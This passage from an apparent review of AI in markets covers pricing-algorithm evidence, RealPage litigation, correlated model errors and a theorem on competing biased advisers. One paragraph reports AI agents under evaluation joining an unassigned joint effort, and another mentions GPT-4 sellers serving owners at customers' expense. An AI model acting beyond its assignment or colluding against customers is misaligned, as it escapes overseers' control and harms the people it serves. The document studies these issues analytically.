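To check whether agents have finished adapting, researchers can freeze the behaviour of all agents but one, train that agent further and see whether its reward rises. An outcome is an ε-equilibrium if no agent can gain more than ε by changing its behaviour alone. If retraining raises the agent's reward by 5 per cent, ε is at least 5 per cent of its original reward. If the reward does not rise, the outcome may still not be an equilibrium, because a better learner might find an improvement that this one missed. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that the forced price cuts in the Q-learning experiments missed profitable deviations in the same way.

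The Crash shows why a market can be stable without being in equilibrium. If five firms hold their price at 2 and customers compare three of them, a firm that cuts its price to 1.95 nearly quadruples its daily profit. The gain would last because the other firms are instructed not to match the cut. The market therefore stays stable only as long as no owner changes their firm's instructions.

In *Analyzing Micro-Founded General Equilibrium Models with Many Agents using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Curry, Trott and colleagues used retraining to check a business-cycle model with 100 consumers, ten firms and a government. Ordinary training did not find meaningful solutions, so they introduced the learning problem in stages. In a version of the model with foreign trade, several very different outcomes passed the check as approximate equilibria, so passing does not show which one a real economy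 with the same people and firms would reach.

They defined these equilibria over types of agent, such as consumers or firms, rather than over individuals. The distinction matters when all agents of a type change their behaviour together. If all five firms in The Crash cut their price from 2 to 1.95, each firm's daily profit falls from 4 to 3.70, so firms as a type have no reason to cut, even though any one firm acting alone does.

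### Households that have read the textbook

*EconAgent* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses language models as households that decide each month how much to work and spend. Its simulated economy reproduced two familiar patterns better than simulations with earlier kinds of agents did. Inflation tended to be lower when unemployment was higher (the Phillips curve), and output growth tended to be weaker when unemployment rose (Okun's law).

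Reproducing both patterns is weak evidence that the agents behave like real households, because language models are trained on text that describes these patterns. An agent told that unemployment is high may spend less because it is imitating how people behave, or because it is repeating what textbooks say about them. A simulation's own rules can also create a pattern. If output is defined as whatever employed people produce, it falls when fewer people work, however the agents decide whether to work.

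Suppose an accurate model of households would reproduce the two patterns 90 per cent of the time, and a model that repeated textbooks would do so 80 per cent of the time. If a model seemed equally likely to be either kind beforehand, seeing the patterns would raise the probability that it is accurate only from 50 to 53 per cent.

In *LLM Economist* (2025), by Karten, Li and colleagues, language models play both the workers and the planner who taxes them. The workers' incomes and personal details follow US census statistics, and the planner's taxes produced higher welfare than Saez's optimal tax formula. But here too, the workers' responses to a tax may come from text about taxes in the model's training data.

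A stronger test would use a situation where copying the textbook gives the wrong answer. Researchers could change the rules of the simulated economy so that the usual relationship between unemployment and inflation should reverse, or compare the agents' choices with household data collected after the model's training ended.

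## Field evidence on pricing algorithms

In a real market, unlike a simulated one, researchers rarely know which firms use pricing algorithms or how the algorithms work, and they cannot rerun the market without them. Firms also choose when to adopt an algorithm, so a later rise in prices may have another cause. Even if an algorithm raises a firm's prices, it may do so by forecasting demand better, which need not weaken competition.

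Researchers have made progress on these problems in three markets: German petrol, online retail and rented flats in the United States. The software they studied predates GPT-4, so the results are more relevant to the theory and the Q-learning simulations than to the experiments with language models.

### German petrol stations

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time to a government unit, which shares the data with apps and navigation systems. This helps drivers find cheap fuel, but it also lets pricing software track every rival's prices. According to trade publications, software that sets petrol prices with AI became widely available in Germany in 2017.

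Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used the price data to study how the software affected competition. They had no list of the stations that bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices, a method that two of the team, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain in an article with the same title. They tracked four markers: how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly its prices reacted to crude oil shocks and to local weather. For each marker, a statistical test picked the week in which the station's behaviour changed most. A station counted as an adopter if the weeks for at least two markers fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations met this criterion.

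Chance could produce many such matches, because the test always picks some week. If a station's four dates fell at random over three years, at least two would be within four weeks of each other about 27 per cent of the time. The timing is better evidence than the number of matches, because most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, just as the software became available.

A skilled manager might both buy pricing software and earn more for other reasons, so Assad and colleagues relied on decisions by the brands' headquarters. Brands had helped their stations pay for earlier technology, such as electronic payment. If a brand does the same for pricing software, its stations will tend to adopt it for reasons unrelated to their local markets. Brands' decisions are not public, so the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a stand-in. With this technique,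 called an instrumental variable, they estimated that adoption raised a station's margin, the gap between its retail price and the wholesale price, by roughly 15 per cent.

The estimate would be wrong if brands introduced the software at the same time as another change that affects margins. Shell started a price-matching policy in 2015, according to a draft of the study by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021). That was too early to explain the later rise in margins, but a similar change in 2017 could have distorted the estimate.

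Comparing local markets helps explain why margins rose. Assad and colleagues found no increase at stations with no local rivals, though software that only forecasts demand or wholesale costs should help those stations too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, and were then almost 40 per cent higher than where none had. In the 2021 draft, a rise of 38 per cent equalled 3.2 cents a litre, or €1.60 on a 50-litre tank.

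In every version of Assad's study, margins did not rise for monopolists or in two-station markets where only one station adopted a pricing algorithm. The size of the effect is less certain. A 2020 draft found that margins rose by 9 per cent on average, and by 28 per cent in two-station markets where both stations adopted. The 2021 draft, which used only three markers of adoption and classified about 30 per cent of stations as adopters, gave 9 and 38 per cent.

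Two other findings resemble the simulations. In the 2021 draft, margins began to rise only about a year after every station in a market had adopted pricing algorithms, which is consistent with the algorithms needing time to learn. Stations in those markets also became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, as the Q-learners of Calvano and colleagues did, but the stations did not become more likely to follow a price rise.

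Neither finding shows that the programs learned to collude. Vendors train their software on past data before a station uses it, so the delay may have had another cause, such as managers taking time to trust the recommendations. A simple instruction to match rivals' cuts would produce the same immediate response. The programs could also have made correlated errors, like the simulated sellers that stopped trying lower prices.

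Another possibility is that neighbouring stations bought from the same vendor, which could then coordinate their prices. Assad and colleagues could not see which software each station used, and Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census to find out. They also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the software firms or petrol brands.

### Fast rules that do not learn

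A program can raise prices without learning anything, as long as it reacts faster than its rival. Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each sells 12 − 2p + r units, where p is its own price in pounds and r is its rival's. If both set their prices once a week, the Nash price is £4 and each earns £32. If they acted as a cartel, they would charge £6 and earn £36 each.

Now suppose seller B installs a program that checks A's price every minute and always charges 20p less. If A charges p, it sells

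12 − 2p + (p − 0.20) = 11.8 − p.

A's profit, p(11.8 − p), is highest at a price of £5.90. B then charges £5.70. A earns £34.81 and B earns £37.05, both more than before. Both prices have risen by more than 40 per cent, even though B's program only ever undercuts A, because A can no longer gain customers from B by cutting its price. B would cut its own price within a minute.

How much prices rise depends on the rule B's program follows. If it instead always set the most profitable price given A's current price, A would charge £4.29 and B £4.07.

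Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, model markets in which some firms can change prices more often than others and a firm can choose a rule that reacts to rivals' prices. They find that simple rules can raise prices in a competitive equilibrium, lead firms to charge different prices, and increase the harm from mergers.

Brown and MacKay based their model on the behaviour of real online retailers, some of which change prices more often than others and respond to rivals automatically. For a 2019 draft, they collected hourly prices of over-the-counter drugs from five major online retailers. In *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, MacKay (2022) argues that the features of pricing algorithms that harm consumers are already standard at large retailers such as Amazon and Walmart, and that the harm does not depend on collusion.

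This mechanism alone does not explain the German results. In the example, one fast seller is enough to raise prices, but margins at the petrol stations rose only where every station had adopted algorithmic pricing. Those stations also became quicker to match price cuts, so rules that react to each other might still explain the results.

### Price wars on online marketplaces

In 2016, Chen, Mislove and Wilson identified sellers on Amazon that used pricing algorithms, but they had no information about the software itself. Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* examines the effects of repricing tools, which change online merchants' prices automatically. Customers benefited at first, because merchants that adopted one cut their prices by about 17 per cent and market prices fell by nearly 10 per cent.

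The companies that sell the tools then found a way to avoid these price wars. Suppose two merchants' programs each charge 10p less than the other, down to a minimum of £11. Starting from £20, they soon reach the minimum and stay there. With a "resetting" strategy, one program raises its price back to £20 from time to time. The other then raises its price to £19.90, still 10p below its rival, and prices start falling again. If the reset comes as soon as prices reach the minimum, the average price is about £15.50 instead of £11.

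Musolff finds that these strategies work on real merchants. When one merchant adopted resetting in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, its competitors' prices and the market price both eventually rose by 11.4 per cent. If this rise followed the earlier fall in the same market, a price of £100 would drop to about £90 and then return to just over £100. Buyers would lose the benefit of the price war but pay little more than before the tools arrived.

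Prices could rise if more merchants used resetting. In the model that fits the data best, the average price over a cycle equals the monopoly price. But such cycles are still fairly rare, even among products where at least one merchant uses a repricing tool.

These results do not test the Q-learning simulations, because repricing tools typically follow fixed rules. They do show that people can supply strategies that the software does not learn itself. A vendor that knows price wars are costly can write rules to counter them and sell those rules to all its customers.

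### Landlords with the same software

Independent learners can coordinate only through the prices they observe. A software company that advises many competing firms can see their private data and calculate prices for all of them, so it doesn't need trial and error or punishment to coordinate them. In the earlier example with two sellers, suppose one software company recommends both prices. If its software treats the other seller's price as fixed, it recommends £4 to each. If it assumes both prices move together, it calculates demand for each seller as 12 − p and recommends £6.

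RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In December 2017 it acquired its main competitor, a product called Lease Rent Options (LRO). Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, estimate that the two products cover about 10 per cent of all US rentals and more than 30 per cent of those in buildings with at least 20 flats. Property managers reportedly accept 80 to 90 per cent of the recommendations. RealPage says its software estimates how sensitive demand is to price, but it is unclear whether this means demand for one landlord's flats or for those of all the software's users together.

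To find out what the software did to rents, Calder-Wang and Kim compared adopters with other buildings between 2005 and 2019. Their data on rents and occupancy cover 50 metropolitan areas, including 37,216 buildings in 2019. They worked out which management companies had adopted the software, and when, from old conference surveys, press releases and social media. They then derived what each of two explanations would predict for adopters:

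| Situation | If the software only responds better to the market | If it coordinates landlords |
|---|---|---|
| Recession | Lower rents and higher occupancy than non-adopters | Higher rents and lower occupancy than non-adopters |
| Boom | Higher rents and lower occupancy than non-adopters | Higher rents and lower occupancy than non-adopters |
| More nearby buildings use the software | Adopters' rents and occupancy move in the same direction | Adopters' rents rise and occupancy falls |

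In the recession of 2008 to 2010, adopters charged less than similar buildings and filled more of their flats. The software therefore helped landlords respond to the market, and some tenants benefited. In the recovery of 2014 to 2016, adopters charged more and had more empty flats, which fits both explanations.

The number of nearby users is a better test of coordination. Where more neighbouring buildings used the same product, adopters charged higher rents and had lower occupancy. Responding better to the market cannot by itself produce this combination. The number of neighbours using the other product had no significant effect. But a rise in local costs shared by all of these buildings could also have raised rents and reduced occupancy.

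Calder-Wang and Kim therefore modelled how renters in ten cities choose among buildings, estimating how many tenants a building loses when it raises the rent and where they go. They then calculated the markup each building would charge if its landlord maximised only its own profit, and the markup if all users of the same software maximised their joint profit. Subtracting each markup from the rent gives the cost implied by that assumption. If the assumption is right, the unexplained part of the cost should be unrelated to factors that affect markups but not costs.

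Before the 2017 acquisition, a model in which users of the same product maximized joint profit fitted the data better than one in which each maximized its own. There was no significant evidence of coordination between users of different products. The software is therefore a more likely cause than general closeness among landlords, which would give them little reason to coordinate only with users of the same product. The comparison between users of different products is also the closest these data come to testing whether separate algorithms collude with each other, and it provides no support for such collusion. This is weak evidence against the Q-learning results, since neither product is known to use reinforcement learning.

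Calder-Wang and Kim estimate the difference in markup at $25 per flat per month in 2019. They put the total at about $1.5 billion a year across 4.2 million flats, although $25 a month on that many flats comes to $1.26 billion.

*The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, had reached a much larger figure. It also separates the effect of coordination from any benefits of better pricing. The National Low Income Housing Coalition's summary, *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*, gives the estimate as $70 a month per flat and more than $3.8 billion in 2023.

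The smaller estimate may reflect how full the buildings are. According to a PYMNTS article drawing on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, a landlord with few empty flats cannot take many tenants from a rival that raises its rents. Such landlords already compete less, so coordination raises their rents less.

Calder-Wang and Kim did not have access to the software's code, and they say they cannot show how any coordination came about or whether it was illegal. Their test shows which of two explanations fits the data better, but it does not rule out a third. For example, pooled data might change rents by giving each landlord more information. In a preliminary draft, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) try to separate this effect from collusion.

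Landlords may also have coordinated their decisions to buy the software. Harrington (2024) proposes a test for this. Adopters' average price should rise with the number of adopters if firms coordinate their adoption, but should not depend on that number if they adopt independently. The higher rents where more neighbours use the same product point towards coordinated adoption, but rising local costs could also explain them.

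### The case against RealPage

The US government and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six landlords to the case in January 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the plaintiffs alleged that landlords had unlawfully agreed to share private data through RealPage's software, including data on new leases, renewals and expected occupancy. They also alleged that RealPage had designed the software to align landlords' prices. For example, rules called "guardrails" allegedly overrode the model in ways that tended to push rents up. If so, the high rents came partly from deliberate design, not only from what a model had learned.

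RealPage agreed to settle with the federal government in November 2025. Its software may now generally use only public data and the property owner's own private data to recommend a rent. RealPage may train its models on other landlords' data, but only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. It may not stop landlords from rejecting a recommendation, and any limits on price changes must be the same for increases and decreases. An independent monitor will serve for three years.

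In May 2026, Dixon's *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* reported that a federal judge had approved the settlement. WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* reports that RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing and that North Carolina is continuing with its own claims. RealPage has argued that the federal settlement makes the states' claims moot. In September 2026, a group of states asked the court to reject that argument (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).

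Several landlords have settled with the federal government too. The Department of Justice's list of court filings, *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. RealPage, Inc*, includes proposed judgments from 2025 for Cortland, Greystar and LivCor. Mealey's *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026) reports that the judge has since issued the final judgment for LivCor.

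In July 2026, the government proposed a settlement with Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 flats. The settlement would bar Willow Bridge from using pricing software that draws on other landlords' private data, and from agreeing with a competing manager to use a particular product (Department of Justice, *Competitive Impact Statement*, 2026).

Renters brought a separate class action against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. A federal court in Tennessee gave final approval to settlements worth about $360 million in October 2026, as Monterose (2026) reported in *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*. None of these settlements includes a finding that the software raised rents. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, quotes a legal expert who does not expect the case to be the last word on algorithmic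 pricing.

The federal settlement gives economists a chance to test whether rivals' private data kept rents high. Competing landlords can still get recommendations from RealPage's models, but the models can no longer use rivals' current private data. If that data kept rents high, rents in buildings that use RealPage should fall relative to rents in similar buildings that don't. If they do not fall, either a common model trained on old data is enough to keep rents high, or the software was not raising them in the first place.

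## Field evidence on correlated behaviour

Landlords who use RealPage's software know that their competitors may use it too. Firms that buy from different suppliers can also make similar decisions, because the suppliers may train their models on similar data. Auditors can run several of these models on the same cases to find out whether their errors coincide.

Suppose three models each err on 10 per cent of cases. If their errors are independent, all three err on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent, of cases. If they always err on the same cases, all three err on 10 per cent. Testing each model separately gives the same result in both situations. But someone who gets a wrong answer from one model can almost always get a correct one from another if the errors are independent, and never can if the models err on the same cases.

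### Commercial prediction services

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced this kind of audit. It used the recorded predictions of nine commercial services, from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, on eleven standard datasets between 2020 and 2022. Three services attempted each of three tasks: recognising emotions in faces, recognising spoken commands, and judging whether a text was positive or negative. The table shows results for four of the datasets, in per cent. If the three services erred independently, the rate at which all three failed together would be the product of their error rates. The joint failure rate cannot exceed the lowest of the three error rates.

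| Dataset | Error of each service | All fail, if independent | All fail, observed | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFDB (faces) | 28.3, 34.3, 38.8 | 3.8 | 15.2 | 28.3 |
| DIGIT (speech) | 21.7, 25.9, 47.2 | 2.7 | 12.9 | 21.7 |
| IMDB (text) | 13.6, 21.9, 48.4 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 13.6 |
| WAIMAI (text) | 11.0, 15.1, 18.1 | 0.3 | 6.5 | 11.0 |

On all eleven datasets, the three services all failed on the same input more often than they would have if their failures were independent. These joint failures were three times as common as independence predicts on IMDB and more than 20 times as common on WAIMAI. On many datasets, the joint failure rate was about half the failure rate of the best service.

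Some of this overlap would occur even if the services had nothing in common, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose the three models with 10 per cent error each fail on 35 per cent of the hardest quarter of cases and on 1.7 per cent of the rest. If their errors are independent within each group, all three fail on about 1.1 per cent of cases, more than ten times the 0.1 per cent expected if all cases were equally hard. Toups and colleagues estimate that difficulty alone could explain their results only if about a quarter of cases were roughly 3.5 times as hard as average, which they consider extreme.

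The researchers also used human judgement to gauge how difficult the examples were. On one set of faces, the services failed together more often when human annotators disagreed about the emotion, but sometimes also when the annotators agreed. On 656 images of skin lesions, two diagnostic models failed together about as often as they would if their errors were independent when two dermatologists had both been right. The dermatologists' own errors overlapped more than the models' did, so replacing people with models does not necessarily make errors more correlated.

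Improving one service did little for the people whom all three failed. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's error rate on WAIMAI fell by 2.5 percentage points. Its service corrected 78 cases that both rivals got wrong but made new errors on 78 others that both rivals also got wrong, so the number of joint failures did not change. Across all the improvements that Toups and colleagues studied, cases that both rivals got wrong made up 27 per cent of those available to correct but only 10 per cent of those corrected.

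### Language models that give the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, one from HuggingFace with 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm with 71 models and 14,042 questions.

On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, choosing among them at random would produce a match a third of the time, but the average pair of models matched 60 per cent of the time. On HuggingFace, the average pair matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent by chance.

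Kim and colleagues then estimated which features of a pair of models predicted more agreement. Sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace but only 2.2 on Helm. Sharing a basic architecture added 7.6 points on HuggingFace. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their estimated agreement was 5 points higher on HuggingFace and 13.5 points higher on Helm. Buying from a second developer may therefore provide little protection if both models are among the best available.

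Developers do not always disclose what their models have in common. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the Helm questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

Random choice among three wrong options, which would produce matches on a third of joint errors, is a low baseline because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. If two models independently chose the tempting option in 70 per cent of these errors and each of the other two in 15 per cent, they would match 53.5 per cent of the time. The excess over a third therefore does not measure what the models share, although tempting options do not explain why models with the same developer or architecture match more often.

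The tests can also produce apparent agreement. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a science question that all four tested models answered with D, although the official answer was B, and notes that flawed questions could explain some shared errors. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) rotated the answer options and found that, apart from overall skill, the main pattern in 24 models' errors was a preference for certain letters, though one small model accounted for much of this pattern.

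### What a second opinion is worth

Developers use language models as judges to choose the better of two responses, and they may treat agreement among judges as evidence that the choice is right. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three recent models from different companies. On 400 pairs of responses with known answers, each judge was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. When one judge erred, another also erred 64 per cent of the time, 7.7 times the rate expected if their errors were independent.

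The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.56. For n judges with average correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

or about 1.4 for these three. A majority vote was right 93.3 per cent of the time. Three independent judges, each right 92 per cent of the time, would have reached about 98 per cent.

Using models from different companies did not clearly reduce the correlation on this test. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. Some of the correlation arises because some cases are harder than others. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for which cases the other leading models found hard, the average correlation among all six fell from about 0.47 to 0.28.

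Leading models shared far fewer errors with small open models, with an average correlation of 0.07. Adding five small models to the six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger group's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, less often than the three best judges, because the small models were much less accurate. On a second test, of safety, the mixed group did best. Adding different models therefore helps only if the benefit of diversity outweighs the loss of accuracy.

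*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar limit to voting. When models failed on a legal question, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. Fifteen independent models, each right only 75 per cent of the time, would have a correct majority about 98 per cent of the time. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of questions, but a user could not tell which one to believe.

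Pairwise correlations do not determine how often all the models in a group fail together. Suppose three models each err on 10 per cent of cases and each pair fails together on 2 per cent. All three fail together on 2 per cent of cases if the pairs fail on the same cases, but never if each pair fails on different ones.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems and found that every one failed on the same 5.2 per cent. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2 per cent. The 5.2 per cent figure comes from only 17 problems, and the plausible range is 3 to 8 per cent.

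Forecasts bear more directly on markets. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Averaging three equally good forecasts with that correlation would reduce the variance of the error by only 15 per cent, compared with 67 per cent if the errors were independent. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but these come from other research. Part of any such correlation comes from the events themselves, since a surprising outcome makes every reasonable forecaster wrong in the same direction.

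A correlation that high would matter for the shopping agents that Hadfield and Koh discuss. In the earlier example with 10,000 agents, it would raise the typical price error from about ten pence to about £8.80. But forecasting errors may not resemble shopping errors.

### Applicants whom every model rejects

A joint failure can leave a job applicant without a job. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied real recommendations from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants for employers. The data covered 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

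Applicants played online games that measured traits such as attention and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 of the client's current employees from that of other people in the pymetrics database. It reused an applicant's results for up to 330 days, so one poor performance could count against them at several employers. Some employers also shared a model, although few people applied to two employers that shared one.

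The models rejected 41.8 per cent of applications on average. If every position had rejected applicants at that rate independently, about 3 per cent of people who applied to four positions would have been rejected by all four, but 10 per cent were. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4 per cent were rejected by all ten, though that is only about 20 of 522 people. Bommasani and colleagues also calculated a baseline from each position's own rejection rate, and the share of people rejected everywhere they applied exceeded it for every number of applications.

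Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 applications from fictional people to 108 large US companies. The companies rejected the same applicants about as often as they would have if their decisions were independent. But the researchers had made the applications about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so employers that judged them separately and accurately would also tend to reject the same people. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' quality, so they could not separate shared mistakes from shared sound judgement.

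They also asked pymetrics to score a random sample of applicants with 495 of its models. Every applicant was accepted by at least 52 of them. In a simulation where people applied at random to positions related to those they had chosen, an applicant needed to submit 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if rejections had been independent. Acceptance by a model meant only that a human recruiter might consider the application.

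Kim and colleagues simulated employers using language models to screen applicants. They had 20 models rate real résumés against job descriptions, then assumed each firm interviewed the top quarter of its applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used various language models, the figure was about 20 per cent, though some of those applicants may have been unsuitable.

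The employers' results partly support Kleinberg and Raghavan's model of shared rankings. Among the markets that used language models, firms hired the fewest top-rated applicants when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They did best with the latest model from each developer, because those models were more accurate. This held even though the models' errors were more correlated than those of a random selection. When firms shared a model, the applicants they hired got jobs they liked more, because several firms wanted the same people, who could choose between them.

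### Financial markets

Similar behaviour can be more damaging in a financial market, because each sale moves the price to which other traders respond. On 6 May 2010, a futures contract on the main US share index fell by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes and then largely recovered. Staff at US regulators reported later that year that an investment company had started to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, through an automated program. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. When fast traders bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another, volume rose, so the program sold faster.

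Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, examined records of individual trades from the day of the crash and the three days before it. The most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. They normally held small positions for short periods, and they did not absorb the large sale that day.

The 2010 Flash Crash is evidence about fast automated trading, but not about machine learning. The selling program followed a fixed rule that people had chosen, and Kirilenko and colleagues classified traders by how they traded, not by whether their software learned. The crash therefore cannot show whether real AI traders learn to act together, as simulated ones can.

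In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75 per cent of UK financial firms said they already used AI. Outside suppliers provided about a third of the applications, and only 2 per cent of all applications made decisions without any human involvement. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) that widespread use of similar models could lead firms to take correlated positions and react in the same way under stress.

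The Financial Stability Board, an international body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators, reported in October 2025 that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring AI adoption and lacked consistent data. Counting suppliers would not be enough to measure the risk of herding, because two banks can use the same model for different purposes, and the results for language models suggest that models from different suppliers may make much the same mistakes. A direct test would check whether firms that use similar models trade more alike after the same news than firms that use different models.

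### An unassigned joint effort

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of AI agents under evaluation had joined an effort in July that nobody had assigned to them. This was a single event with no comparison group, so it does not show how often such agents would do the same. The agents also exchanged messages, so they might not have made the same choice independently. The event is not evidence of a market equilibrium either, because there was no price that balanced supply and demand, and the report does not establish that each agent was doing the best it could given what the others did.

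## Whether competition makes models better or worse aligned

People usually call a model aligned if it does what its user or owner wants. In a market, it also matters whether the model harms anyone else, and whether customers and firms choose the models that behave well. The GPT-4 sellers that Fish and colleagues tested served their owners very well, but at their customers' expense. A shopping agent that accepts the first offer fails its own user without hurting bystanders. Competition might drive such shopping agents out of the market but still reward sellers that fix prices. Karten and colleagues' Economic Alignment Score might also reward those sellers.

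### Several biased advisers

The case that competition helps rests on a theorem by Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. In the theorem's setup, a user must choose an action a, and the best choice depends on a fact y that she doesn't know. Several AI models have information about y, but each has its own objective for what she does. Each developer decides in advance how its model will answer, as a company does when it releases a model. The user knows how each model behaves and uses them as well as she can.

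No single model needs to share her preferences. The theorem requires only that some weighted average of the models' utilities Uᵢ, plus a constant c, stays within ε of her own utility u for every action and every fact:

|Σᵢ wᵢ · Uᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

The weights wᵢ cannot be negative and add up to 1. In geometrical terms, her utility lies approximately in the convex hull of theirs.

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults models built by drug companies. Suppose half of her patients need drug A, half need drug B, and only the models can identify which drug a patient needs. The doctor scores 1 point for each correct prescription. Each of two companies' models scores the same point, plus 2 points whenever she prescribes its company's drug, rightly or wrongly. Each model therefore scores higher when its company's drug is prescribed wrongly (2 points) than when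 its rival's is prescribed correctly (1 point). But the two models' average score is always the doctor's score plus 1, so the condition holds exactly and ε is zero.

If company A's model were the only one, it would recommend A for everybody, and the doctor would be right half the time. Suppose instead that she evaluates both models and uses the one that serves her better, which is one of the games that Collina and colleagues analyse. Let v be the share of patients she treats correctly and p the share who get drug A. Company A's model averages v + 2p points per patient, and company B's averages v + 2(1 − p). If v were below 1, either model could get her to use it by switching to honest advice, and would then average 1 + 2 × ½ = 2 points. In a Nash equilibrium neither can gain by switching, so both averages would have to be at least 2 and their sum, 2v + 2, at least 4. That is impossible if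 v is below 1, so v must be 1, which means that every patient gets the right drug.

The general proof works the same way. In every equilibrium of this game, the user gets at least what a perfectly aligned model would give her, minus 2ε. The same bound holds for a user who consults all the models at once, if an aligned model could lead her to the best action.

Second opinions are not enough unless the developers also respond to one another. In another example from Collina and colleagues, two thirds of defendants are guilty, and a judge scores 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. A prosecutor gains only from convictions and a defence lawyer only from acquittals, and their scores add up to the judge's. Suppose each advises her as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, since without advice the judge would convict everyone. The defence lawyer calls every innocent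 defendant innocent, along with half of the guilty ones. The judge then averages 5/3, the same as with no advice, whereas in equilibrium, when the two advisers respond to each other, she averages 2.

### When the advisers share a bias

Suppose instead that both medical models score 2 extra points for any prescription, whichever company makes the drug, and that a third of patients need A, a third need B and a third need nothing. A model that gives honest advice scores 1 + 2 × 2/3, or about 2.33 points per patient. One that also recommends a drug to the healthy patients scores 2/3 + 2, or about 2.67. Neither model gains by becoming honest, so the doctor treats a third of her patients wrongly. The theorem gives her no guarantee here because every weighted average of the two models has the same bias.

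The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If each company gained only from its own drug, each model would score no treatment above the rival's drug for a healthy patient. The doctor would then treat everyone correctly in equilibrium, even though the average of the models' scores still favours prescribing. The risk is greatest when the models' scores favour the same wrong treatment.

Collina and colleagues suggest that the condition could arise by chance if every developer aims at the user's preferences and misses independently. With 10 actions, 10 possible facts and an ε of 0.05, their formula requires about 1,660 models for 95 per cent confidence that the condition holds. Adding models removes only independent errors, and the leading language models share many errors.

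Their own experiments show the same problem. They had GPT-4.1 mini rate films under 100 rephrasings of one prompt and compared the results with people's average ratings. The best weighted average of the 100 versions had 71 per cent less squared error than the best single version, but a simple average did worse than the best single version. If the errors had been independent, averaging would have cancelled most of them out. In a test on opinion surveys, weighted combinations of nine language models matched individual people's answers better than any one model did. Both tests measure average error, whereas the theorem depends on the largest error over all actions and facts.

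The theorem's guarantee also applies only to the user. If a landlord wants the highest rent he can get, competition between advisers will give him the advice that a model perfectly aligned with that aim would give, and his tenants will pay higher rent. The theorem further assumes that the user knows how well each model serves her. A doctor may learn over time which model was right, but a shopper comparing two sales pitches often has no other information.

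### Training to win an audience

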